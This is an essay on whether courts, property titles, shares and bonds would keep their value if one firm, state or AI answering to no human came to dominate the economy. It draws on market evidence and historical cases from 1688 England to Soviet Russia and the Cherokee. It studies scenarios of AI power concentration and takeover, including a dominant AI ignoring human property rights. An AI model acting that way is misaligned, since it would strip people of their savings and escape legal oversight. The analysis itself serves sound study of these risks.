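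The owner could insure everyone else against almost anything, because replacing everything they own would cost the owner about 2% of its assets. Nobody could insure the owner, since a loss of 3% of its assets would be more than everyone else owns.

Market prices need independent owners most of all. The price of copper for delivery in five years combines the guesses of miners, carmakers and speculators, who each lose money if they guess badly. If one owner bought nearly all the copper, the price would mainly reflect what it chose to offer. A very capable AI might plan well without a market, but outsiders would lose a source of information about the owner. Today, investors who doubt a company can sell its bonds, and everyone sees the price fall.

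More of finance would survive if the dominant owner were a firm with millions of shareholders. A young shareholder could buy shares from an older one who wanted money to spend, and a bank could accept shares as collateral. But nobody could diversify, because any portfolio would consist mostly of the same firm. If a state owned everything, its citizens would have no shares to trade. If the AI answered to no human, people would have only their 2% to lend and insure with.

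### Who owes what

The main kinds of claim depend on different parties:

| Claim | Who has to pay | Who can make them pay |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the dominant firm | The firm, if its directors declare a dividend | Courts that apply company law |
| Share in another firm | That firm, on the same terms | The same courts |
| Government bond | The state | Its own courts, and lenders who might refuse to lend again |
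| Money | The bank, for a deposit; nobody, for a banknote | Courts and bank regulators, for a deposit |
| Land | A tenant, if there is one; everyone else only has to keep off | Courts and police |
| Insurance against job loss | The insurer | Courts and insurance regulators |

A share in the dominant firm carries no promise of a fixed payment, so its owner could get very little without anyone breaking the law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes an example. Ordinary buyers will get one vote per share. A company owned by the seven founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. The company must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people it affects and against its stated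 purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the directors spent a huge profit on that purpose, they would have a legal defence that the directors of an ordinary company lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely and says there will be no dividends.

Shares in other firms could lose their value even if every court worked perfectly. Suppose a parts maker has sales of £100 million and costs of £90 million. If the dominant firm becomes its only customer and forces it to cut its prices by 10%, the profit falls to zero. The shareholders still own the parts maker, but they have nobody to sue unless the pressure broke competition law.

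A government pays its bondholders out of taxes. Suppose it owes a year's national output and pays 3% interest. If a firm that makes 90% of output stops paying tax, the interest takes 30% of what everyone else makes. A government that borrows in its own currency can print the money instead, and bondholders get every pound they were promised but can buy less with it. It can also change the terms by law, as the United States did in 1933 when it voided promises to pay in gold. Governments usually avoid doing either because they will want to borrow again. A state that owned a dominant AI could easily pay its old debts, but it would have less reason to do so because it might never need another loan.

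Money is unusual because nobody owes the holder of a banknote any goods. Sellers accept the note because they can spend it or pay taxes with it. A dominant firm would accept pounds as long as it had taxes, wages or rents to pay in pounds. If it escaped taxation and bought nothing from people, it would have no use for pounds. Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI warned its investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and that they would be wise to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Even if a company paid investors everything it owed them, they might find that money no longer bought what they wanted, or that they no longer needed it because most goods were nearly free.

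Land could do better. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that land and commodities could become far more valuable if AI can replace workers but not land, though they call that condition highly uncertain. Land prices also depend on interest rates. A field that earns £10,000 a year in rent for ever is worth £500,000 at an interest rate of 2% but only £100,000 at 10%, so the rent would have to rise fivefold to keep the price the same. Unlike a bondholder, an owner who lives on her land doesn't need anyone to pay her. But she can't move the land out of a dominant party's reach, and she still needs money for any property tax.

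Robin Hanson has proposed insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds, because few of its customers' houses burn down in the same year. Mass job loss would hit nearly every policyholder at once. If 100 million people each had a policy that paid £20,000 a year, the insurers would owe £2 trillion a year. They could pay only if they held assets that gained value when AI took over the work, which would mostly be shares in AI firms. The policy would then be only as reliable as the shares behind it, though it would help people who would never have bought such shares. The insurer and its customers would also have to agree on when robots had taken most jobs, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree on when AGI had arrived.

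Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### What a share price can reveal

Investors pay a lot for shares in AI firms. A simple valuation shows that they could do so even without being confident that courts will still protect shareholders when those firms are extremely powerful.

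Suppose that a share will pay 50 times its current price if its firm becomes dominant and still honours its shares. Let *p* be the probability that the firm becomes dominant and *q* the probability that it then honours its shares. If *p* is 0.05, and we ignore discounting and attitudes to risk, this outcome adds

0.05 × q × 50 = 2.5q

to the value of the share for every $1 of its price. If *q* is 1, it adds $2.50, so the share is a bargain even if it pays nothing in any other future. If *q* is 0.2, it adds $0.50.

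Now suppose that an analyst sees the $1 price and works out that $0.50 of it comes from futures in which the firm does fairly well without dominating. The other $0.50 must come from dominance, so

50pq = 0.5, and therefore pq = 0.01

Investors might see a 5% chance of dominance (*p*) and a 20% chance that the firm would then honour its shares (*q*). Or they might see a 1% chance of dominance and trust the courts completely. The share price would be the same in both cases because it reflects only the product *pq*, so a high price is not evidence that investors expect the law to hold. It does rule out the most extreme distrust, because *p* can't be above 1 and *q* must therefore be at least 1% in this example.

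An analyst could try to estimate *p* separately, for instance from forecasters who post probabilities online without betting money. If they put the probability of dominance at 5%, *q* would be 20%. But the forecasters might not share the investors' views.

A bond loses value if the debtor comes under a dominant party's control and stops paying. If the same *p* and *q* apply to the bond, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*), which is 4% if *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, and nothing if *p* is 1% and *q* is 100%. In principle, then, bond prices could help distinguish the two cases. But if a bond repays everything in a single payment after thirty years, a 4% expected loss raises its yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end, by only about 0.14 percentage points. Ordinary economic news can move yields by that much.

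### What interest rates have shown

Chow and colleagues wanted to know whether investors expected AI to transform the economy at all. They argued that the best place to look was the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders are then harder to find, and borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the standard model, the real rate is

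r = ρ + δ + θg

where ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and θ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1%, θ at 0.5 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define a successful AI transformation, gives 16%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add another ten points.

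Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. On average, real rates rose by about half a percentage point when expected growth rose by one point, although expected growth explained only a small part of the changes in rates. The real rate on ten-year American bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, far below the level implied if markets expected AI to transform the economy. In the forum post that first set out the argument, they concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either AI would not transform the economy for decades or markets were badly wrong.

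They thought share prices were a worse guide, partly because a government might nationalise a successful AI company, or the company might have promised its profits away. This is the same problem as with *q*, and interest rates have it too. Someone who expects to lose her savings to a dominant AI has as little reason to save as someone who expects to die. Low rates in 2022 suggested that few investors feared such a loss, but didn't show whether they trusted the law or just didn't expect a dominant AI.

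High interest rates would be hard to interpret too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because AI labour will go to those who already own the most. One-year interest rates in the model reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households would have reason to compete only if their existing wealth still counted after AI arrived, so high rates caused by this competition would be a sign of trust in legal continuity. But rates could be just as high if investors expected extinction or expropriation.

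Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth could affect saving differently. More of the same goods might make people want to save less, but someone who expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save more to afford it.

Later evidence points the opposite way from the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI closer. Around the other 13, the changes were not statistically significant.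 Leaving out two or three well-chosen dates can also make the main result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that faster AI progress would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, for example that the gains from AI might go to rich households that save a lot and want safe assets. The blog post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields mean lower growth. Related research by Howard Kung and colleagues suggests that good news about AI makes government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

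The last explanation matters most for legal continuity, because AI can improve the government's finances only if the government can tax the proceeds. If it were right, falling yields would mean that investors expected the state to keep taxing very productive AI firms. Five-year insurance against an American government default should also have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

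*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies kept under their control, and rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Investors may expect downloadable models to spread the gains from AI more widely, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that.

### A hedge that depends on the law

People who fear that AI will take their income may buy AI shares as a hedge, an asset that gains value when the rest of their finances suffer. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, works out what this would do to share prices. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper to his specification. He produced an earlier version, *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), by prompting AI models step by step.

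In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Output rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI firms' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends therefore rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other firms' dividends rise to only 1.2 times theirs. AI shares pay most when the household is poorer and needs the money more, so it will pay extra for them. If a singularity has a 1% chance each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. With no chance of a singularity, both would trade at about 9.5 times.

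Owning AI shares is only a partial hedge, because households can't buy the stakes that founders and early investors keep, or shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen argues that people who can't insure themselves might rationally try to block AI development even if it would probably benefit them. He notes that this result, as stated, holds only if the risk of extinction is ignored.

Chen's model includes a singularity that kills everyone but not one in which AI firms survive and stop honouring their shares. Shareholders get nothing in either case, so the effect on share prices is the same, and his figures for extinction can also be used for a breakdown of the law. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and a fifth of singularities make shares worthless, AI shares trade at 20.5 times their dividends. If the yearly chance is 0.8% and shares always pay, they trade at 21.2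 times their dividends. The yearly chance of a singularity in which shares pay is 0.8% in both cases, and the prices are almost the same.

The hedging motive makes share prices even weaker evidence of trust in the law. Under Chen's assumptions, a household that consumes 25% less values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much. In the earlier example, *pq* would then have to be only about 0.003 to explain the same price. If *p* is 5%, the required *q* falls from 20% to about 6%, so investors might knowingly pay a high price for a hedge that will probably fail.

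Chen suggests that if households can't hedge, the government could tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to everyone else. Suppose output rises tenfold and a household's share of it falls to a twentieth of what it was, so that the household consumes half as much as before. A 30% tax on the owners would raise its consumption to 3.5 times the original level, even if waste used up 27% of the money. Like Trammell and Patel's tax on capital, this works only while the government can collect from the owners.

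### Whether owning capital protects people

The writer L Rudolf L argued in a 2024 essay that capital will matter more after AGI than it does now. Talent is hard to buy today. A rich woman who wants a new medicine has to work out which scientists are good and persuade them to care about her project. If AI could do the research, she could buy as much of it as she could afford. People without capital would lose the value of their labour, which is the main thing they have to sell. They could no longer rise through their work, and governments would have less reason to look after them. *Dos Capital* cites Nikola Jurkovic's blunter point that once human labour has lost its market value, people without capital will either live on some form of charity or die.

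This is a good argument that capital will give its owners an advantage over other people, if someone enforces their titles, but a weaker argument that today's owners will keep their position. When the Industrial Revolution began, Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of its capital and largely controlled its politics. Over the next century or two, the owners of factories and railways overtook them, in many countries without taking any of their land.

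The aristocrats fell behind because the most profitable capital was of a new kind. They could have sold land and bought railway shares, but much of the growth came from new firms that started with a small loan and used their profits to expand. Investors today have a similar problem, because an index fund buys companies already on the stock market and misses those that are private or have not started yet. Chen's hedge has the same gap. Even when outsiders own a new firm, its managers know far more about it and can keep some of the gains for themselves.

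Suppose the economy grows tenfold in each round, while the wealth of today's owners, who start with all of it, grows only fivefold. After seven rounds they are about 78,000 times as rich as they were, but they own less than 1% of all wealth, even though the courts have upheld every title. If they instead lost only 1% of their share per round, they would still own about half of all wealth after 69 rounds.

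Dilution doesn't have to make anyone poor, but it does reduce the owners' influence. People with 1% of all wealth can pay for much less lobbying, newspaper coverage and legal work to defend the law that protects them than people with half of it can. But Assadi's argument about theft implies that a small share is less tempting to take.

If a single firm dominated, how people fared would depend on where they had put their savings. If the firm built all the new capital itself, its shareholders would share in all the growth, and everyone else would fall behind. The firm could still dilute its shareholders by selling new shares cheaply to insiders. Suppose it has 100 shares worth $1 each and sells another 100 for $0.10 each. It is now worth $110, or $0.55 a share, so the old shareholders have lost 45% of their money. They can normally ask a court to stop such a sale or award damages, but that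 protects them only while the firm obeys the court.

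## How legal institutions have fared under technological and economic shock

Courts have protected shareholders and lenders through large upheavals. Britain industrialised while its courts stayed open and its government paid its debts, and American bondholders could still take their cases to the Supreme Court during the Depression. But in Russia, the revolution made shares and government bonds worthless within months. No party to these events could coerce the rest of the world, so they mainly show how law fares under shock when somebody can still resist the most powerful party.

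### England after 1688

Lending to the English Crown was risky in the early seventeenth century. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but did not repay the principal, and forced the lenders to renew the loan every year. They did not get their money back until 1628.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use loans to rulers to show why a ruler's concern for his reputation is not enough to ensure repayment. A king who pays his debts can borrow again, but like Olson's bandit he cares less about the future when he may soon lose power, for instance in a war. He also has less reason to repay once he has found another lender. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

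After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. North and Weingast think the settlement enforced itself because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove another king and gave William III enough revenue to fight France, which he badly wanted to do. Independent courts and the need for the Crown's cooperation to spend money limited Parliament's ability to abuse its new power as the Stuarts had abused theirs.

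Lenders seem to have become more willing to lend to the government after 1688. Government debt rose from about £1 million that year to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. The government paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693 and 3% on one in 1731.

These figures compare one country before and after one event, and North and Weingast warn that they show only broad trends. Interest rates also fell slowly. The government was still paying 8% in 1698 and more than 6% in 1707. The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that borrowing costs stayed high for decades and moved mainly with wars. Gregory Clark found no visible change around 1688 in what private investors earned on land, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure under the Stuarts.

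Scholars also disagree about how much the settlement changed. Cox (2012) considers whether it only wrote down changes that had already happened, but concludes in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that the Revolution was a watershed. Hough and Grier, in *England*, criticize North and Weingast for ignoring what caused the revolution, and describe an alliance of merchants and the navy that had been rising since 1600. If they are right, the new rules held because powerful groups already supported them. Copying the rules into the charter of a dominant AI company would then achieve little unless similar groups could defend them.

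### What industrial Britain kept and rewrote

In Britain, a family that owned a farm in 1760 could still prove its title in 1860, in courts its great-grandparents would have recognised. It might have become much less important, but nobody had taken its land. The government also kept paying its bondholders after the Napoleonic Wars, when it owed about twice the country's yearly output. In 1888 it cut the interest on most of its 3% bonds, but holders who refused the new terms could be repaid in full.

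Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, most of them from the 1750s onwards, covering about a fifth of England. An act typically ended villagers' shared rights over open fields and commons, and commissioners divided the land into private plots. People with legally recognised rights got a plot, though many small owners then had to sell because they couldn't afford the fencing. People who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood by custom, without a recognised right, usually got nothing.

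A similar gap could open in an economy run by AI. Workers have no title to their jobs in the way that a retired teacher has a recorded title to her flat, so courts could uphold every title in the country while most people lost their main source of income.

Company law changed just as much. For most of the eighteenth century, a business needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament to become a corporation, and investors in unincorporated businesses could lose everything they owned if those businesses failed. Parliament let companies incorporate by registration in 1844 and gave their shareholders limited liability in 1855, which capped their losses at what they had agreed to invest. Limited liability moved some risk from shareholders to lenders and suppliers, but it did far less harm than cancelling old debts would have done, because new creditors could see that a company was limited and adjust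 their prices.

The British Parliament abolished a whole class of property in 1833, when it ended slavery in most of the empire. It granted slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. Legal continuity protected those the law already counted as owners, who were well represented in Parliament. A legislature that answered to someone else, such as the head of a dominant firm, would have protected them less.

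### Breaking up Standard Oil

American courts faced more concentrated industrial power. By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of the country's oil. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the group's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran the business. They complied slowly and moved control to New Jersey, where the law let one company own shares in others.

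The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906 under the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the group and gave it six months to comply. It split into 34 companies.

Standard Oil's parent company obeyed the court's breakup order without being forced to. It distributed its shares in the other 33 companies to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller, who held about a quarter of the parent, became richer because the new companies' shares soon rose. He would have risked far more by defying the court, since his fortune was largely in shares, which had value only because courts upheld them. A human owner of a dominant AI firm might reason the same way for as long as he needed courts to protect his shares. An AI that answered to no human might hold no shares, and so might lack this reason to obey.

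Standard Oil dominated one industry but was a small part of the economy. It earned roughly $80 million a year around 1906, or about 0.3% of national output. By 1911 it refined only about 64% of the country's oil, partly because rivals such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around new fields in Texas and elsewhere. The government hardly depended on it, as most of the navy still burned coal. Its refineries and pipelines were on American soil, where marshals could reach them.

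Nineteen years passed between the Ohio ruling against Standard Oil and the company's break-up. In that time, it moved its headquarters on paper and kept trading. Standard Oil was losing market share by the end, so the delay did not stop the courts from breaking it up. A firm that doubled in size every year would have grown about 500,000-fold in those nineteen years.

### Contracts that the law itself changed

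For decades, American bonds had commonly included a gold clause, which entitled the lender to payment in gold coin of a fixed weight or its value. By 1933 about $100 billion of public and private debt carried such a clause, at a time when national output was under $60 billion a year. In June of that year Congress cancelled the clauses, and in January 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. If the clauses had still been in force, debtors would have owed

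35 / 20.67 ≈ 1.69

dollars for every dollar they had borrowed.

In February 1935 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against two creditors who had sought extra payment under the gold clauses in their bonds. One had demanded $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon on a railway bond. The other, John Perry, had asked for about $16,931 for a $10,000 government bond. The Court held that Congress could override gold clauses in private contracts because it controlled the currency. It also held that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise, but that Perry had shown no loss, since he could not legally have kept or exported the gold. Later that year, Congress withdrew people's right to sue the government over the clauses.

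Creditors lost about 41% of the gold they had been promised but much less purchasing power, because prices had fallen so far in the Depression that a dollar in 1935 bought about a quarter more than in 1929. The economist Randall Kroszner found that corporate bond prices rose when the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of gold clauses, apparently because companies were less likely to go bankrupt. Many private lenders were therefore better off with a smaller claim on a company that could pay its debts.

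The ruling is weaker evidence that the law could bind the government. Roosevelt had drafted a radio speech explaining why he would not let a ruling for the creditors take full effect. Because the government got what it wanted, the Court never tested him, and its authority was undamaged.

A smaller case concerned a Minnesota law that let courts give borrowers more time to buy back foreclosed homes. The American Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The Home Building and Loan Association, which held the mortgage on John and Rosella Blaisdell's house in Minneapolis, foreclosed and bought the house in 1932 for about $3,700. The Blaisdells had one year to buy it back. After Minnesota passed the law, a judge extended their deadline to May 1935, provided they paid $40 a month, the fair rent for the house.

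In *Home Building and Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the law, again by five votes to four. The majority stressed that there was an emergency, that the relief was temporary, and that the borrower still owed the debt and interest. The lender kept its claim to the house and would receive up to $960 over two years, but it could not sell or use the house in the meantime. The economic historian Lee Alston found evidence that similar relief for farmers led lenders to make fewer new farm loans.

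In both cases an elected government changed contracts openly, for a large class of debtors, and let creditors challenge the changes in court. This is quite different from a debtor with an army that simply stops paying. But a dominant firm with enough influence over a legislature could use the same procedure to reduce its own debts. Courts would then have to decide whether there was a real emergency, and the 1934 and 1935 decisions would have gone the other way if one justice had switched sides.

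### Russia's lost bonds and the return of markets

The Bolshevik government cancelled the Russian state's debts in February 1918. Before the First World War, about a quarter of French foreign investment had gone to Russia, much of it from small savers who bought government bonds. France settled for $400 million in 1996, a tiny fraction of what the bonds had been worth. The Bolsheviks also nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade, policies later known as War Communism.

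Guive Assadi uses this episode to argue against expropriation, and quotes Trotsky's recollection that Lenin predicted in 1918 that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year. In 1920, large factories produced about 14% of what they had made in 1913. By 1921, farm output was about 60% of the pre-war level, and a famine that would kill roughly five million people was beginning.

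War caused some of this damage. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that Russia's income per head had fallen by about a fifth by 1917, before the Bolsheviks had changed much, and to less than half its 1913 level by 1919. Civil war, a foreign blockade and the loss of territory coincided with the seizures, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. The recovery after the policy changed is better evidence for Assadi, although peace returned at about the same time.

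In March 1921, with peasants in revolt and the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base in mutiny, Lenin replaced grain seizures with a tax. The government set the tax at 240 million poods (about 3.9 million tonnes), down from a requisition target of 423 million the year before, and peasants could sell the grain they had left. Private shops and small workshops reopened. Factory output passed its 1913 level in 1926.

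Markets returned in Soviet Russia, but most people who had lost property did not get it back. The state kept the banks, the large factories, foreign trade and ownership of the land, and bondholders still got nothing. A new trader in Moscow in 1924 could make money and sign contracts, while the man who had owned the trader's building before 1917 had no claim to it. An economy can therefore recover without legal continuity, but people who saved before the break can still lose their savings.

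Lenin retreated because his government couldn't feed its cities or its army without the peasants. In terms of Thompson's model, plunder brought in less each year than a tax would have. A state whose AI ran the farms, or an AI that answered to no human, would not have had this reason to retreat. The concession also lasted only as long as the rulers wanted it. From the late 1920s, Stalin's government again took grain by force and drove peasants into collective farms.

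### The stock markets that closed

The St Petersburg stock exchange shut at the outbreak of war in 1914, reopened in 1917 and closed again two months later, according to Global Financial Data's *August 1914 When Global Stock Markets Closed*. Russia's shareholders are easy to leave out of financial history because their market then stopped producing prices. Anyone who studies only the markets that survived will underestimate how risky shares were.

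Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, tried to correct for the bias of studying only markets that survived. They collected share-price indexes for 39 markets, including many that had broken down. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than in any other market studied. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $1 would grow to about $23.50 at the American rate and to about $1.80 at the median rate. The indexes leave out dividends, so shareholders' total returns were higher everywhere.

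Estimates of long-run stock returns depend on what happens to a market's value when its prices disappear. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives several estimates for a world index. Counting each market only since its last interruption produces a return of 5.35% a year. Including the interrupted years, and assuming that failed markets lost half their value, lowers the return to 4.74%. Over 75 years, that difference reduces the gain from about fifty-fold to about thirty-two-fold.

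Markets that never reopened had fallen by 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for those that later recovered. Prices therefore gave some warning, but an investor who saw a 20% fall could not have known whether her market would recover.

The published study assumed a 75% loss when a market disappeared permanently. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think this loss is too small, because shareholders in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost everything. They also object to linking prices from before and after a temporary closure, as Jorion and Goetzmann did for Germany, because the linked index tracks the companies regardless of who owned them. A Jewish family in Berlin whose shares the Nazi state had taken did not benefit when German share prices recovered in the 1950s.

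Białkowski and Ronn go to the other extreme and count German shares as worthless from 1933, although many Germans kept theirs. They acknowledge that this is an upper bound on the loss. Their objection still matters for AI, because a stock index could rise sharply even after a dominant firm or state had taken most of the shares from their earlier owners.

Britain and the United States look much safer in hindsight than they did at the time. In dollars and after inflation, British shares lost 55% of their value between February 1938 and July 1940, when a German invasion seemed possible. British courts never stopped working, but investors in 1940 could not have known they would continue. In 1920 Argentina was among the ten richest countries, and an investor might reasonably have chosen it over the United States.

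*Is The United States A Lucky Survivor* (Van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter, 2020) tries to measure how much luck has added to the returns on American shares. It uses total returns, including dividends, for 55 countries from 1920 to 2020, and defines a crash as a year in which shares lost more than 30%. American shares have earned about six percentage points a year more than safe short-term loans. The paper attributes about two of those points to luck and to investors gradually learning that American crashes were rarer than they had feared.

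Their method lets an investor learn about one country from the crashes of others. In its simplest form, if a country has had Y crashes in τ years, the estimated yearly risk is

(Y + α) / (τ + α + β)

where α and β summarise what the other countries have shown, as if the investor had already seen α bad years and β good ones. The same formula can be applied to legal breakdown. Suppose that other countries' history counts as one year of breakdown and 49 years without. A country with a clean record of 100 years then has an estimated risk of 1/150, or about 0.7% a year, and an 82% chance of getting through a thirty-year bond. With a clean record of only 25 years, the risk is 1/75 and the chance is 67%. Someone who looked only at the country's own record would put the risk at zero in both cases.

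These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the choice of α and β. Adding the failed countries corrects only one kind of bias. None of the 55 countries had an AI that produced most of the world's output, so even the full record could understate the risk.

### Rulers who take and debtors who don't pay

The Russian and Chinese stock markets disappeared because new governments abolished shareholders' rights. Slow courts and dishonest debtors also cause losses, but they seldom wipe out a whole market. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) tested whether an economy suffers more from weak "property rights institutions", which protect people against the government and powerful elites, or from weak "contracting institutions", which help ordinary people enforce agreements with each other.

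To measure the first, they mainly used a score from one to seven for how tightly a country's rules constrain its executive. For the second, they used an index of the formal steps needed to collect on a bounced cheque, and similar measures for a commercial debt. Enforcement varies widely between countries. Enforcing a simple debt contract took an average of 495 days in the Dominican Republic and cost more than four times the average person's yearly income, while in New Zealand it took 50 days and cost less than 12% of yearly income.

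Rich countries can afford better courts, so simply comparing them with poor countries can't show whether better courts made them rich. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore studied former European colonies, using history to isolate differences that today's wealth could not have caused. Countries where early European settlers died in large numbers tend to have weaker limits on their rulers today. Former British colonies tend to have simpler court procedures than former French or Spanish ones. Because these two patterns are largely separate, Acemoglu and Johnson could estimate the effect of limits on rulers separately from the effect of court procedures.

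In the main comparison, which covers 51 former colonies, one extra point on the seven-point scale of limits on rulers is associated with income per head about 2.7 times as high. Investment and lending are also much higher where these limits are tighter. Once the limits are taken into account, complicated courts have no clear effect on income, investment or the amount of lending. They are associated with smaller stock markets, perhaps because outside shareholders rely on courts more than banks do.

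Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by what people can do about each problem. A lender who distrusts the courts can charge more interest, lend only to people she knows, or ask for collateral. None of this helps if the government takes the collateral, because nobody can enforce a contract against the government.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. A plain comparison of the same countries puts it at about 1.4 times for each point, and the larger figure depends on the assumption that settlement history affected incomes only through the institutions measured. Critics have questioned the records of settlers' deaths and suggested that settlers also brought schooling and skills, which could have raised incomes directly. Acemoglu and Johnson note that their main score covers limits on the executive but leaves out other powerful elites. The score would therefore apply better to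 a state that controlled a dominant AI than to a private firm that did.

Dominance by one party would affect contracting institutions and property rights institutions very differently. A dominant party might let courts settle disputes between a landlord and a tenant, or even make those courts faster and cheaper with AI judges. This would be rule by law, in which the dominant party governs others through law but is not bound by it. By Acemoglu and Johnson's measures, such a society could have excellent contracting institutions and almost no property rights institutions, and their results suggest that ordinary people in it would invest very little.

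A human ruler who seizes property makes the country poorer, as Lenin found. A dominant AI that did most of the investing itself would lose much less by seizing property, so the historical link between secure property and growth might no longer hold.

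## When one side was far stronger

From the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, European states, settlers and companies overpowered peoples who became less and less able to stop them. These encounters were closer to coercive dominance than the Depression-era bond cases or the break-up of Standard Oil were. Guive Assadi argues that the conquerors usually took only part of what they could have, and that taking more was often a mistake. By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people long ignored the property rights of other cultures, and predicts that AIs will ignore those of humans.

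The table compares five cases. Its answers are rough, partly because the gap in power changed over time.

| Case | Gap in power | Shared legal system? | Did the strong need the weak's labour or trade? | Rival powers | Property and treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | Modest in 1790, huge by 1838 | Partly, through treaties and federal courts | Some trade, but mainly wanted land | Britain and Spain, until about 1820 | Broken treaties; loss of nearly all eastern land |
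| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Huge by 1830 | No | No | None in practice | No treaty; loss of all land |
| Māori | Modest in 1840, wide by 1870 | Yes, from 1840 | Yes, until about 1860 | France, briefly | Over nine-tenths of land lost by 1920; partial redress later |
| Mexico and Peru | Wide after the conquest | Yes, with separate rules for Indigenous people | Yes, heavily | Few, but Crown and settlers often disagreed | Some nobles and towns kept land; forced labour for many |
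| India | Modest in 1750, wide by 1820 | Partly | Yes, for taxes and soldiers | France and Indian states | Many princes and landlords kept property; several broken treaties |

### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

In 1790 the United States had little money and hardly any army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. According to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, by Carlos, Feir and Redish, the government had by then concluded that buying Indigenous land was cheaper than seizing it. Congress banned purchases of land from Indian nations except by public treaty. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that he would rather send soldiers against settlers who intruded on Indian land than fight a war for those settlers, because the war would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

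The stronger side's foreign rivals also helped the weaker side. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that conflicts among the European powers had given "importance and security" to the Indian nations near them, because each power wanted them as allies. That protection had ended by about 1820, after Britain made peace with the United States and Spain gave up Florida. Some 16,500 Cherokee then faced a country of about 13 million people.

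The Cherokee had already joined the American economy and adopted many of its institutions. They farmed, some of them owned slaves, and in 1827 they set up a constitutional government. Georgia responded with laws that abolished this government and its courts and gave Cherokee land to white citizens. As the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* recounts, the Cherokee sued, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction. The next year it heard the appeal of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. The Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

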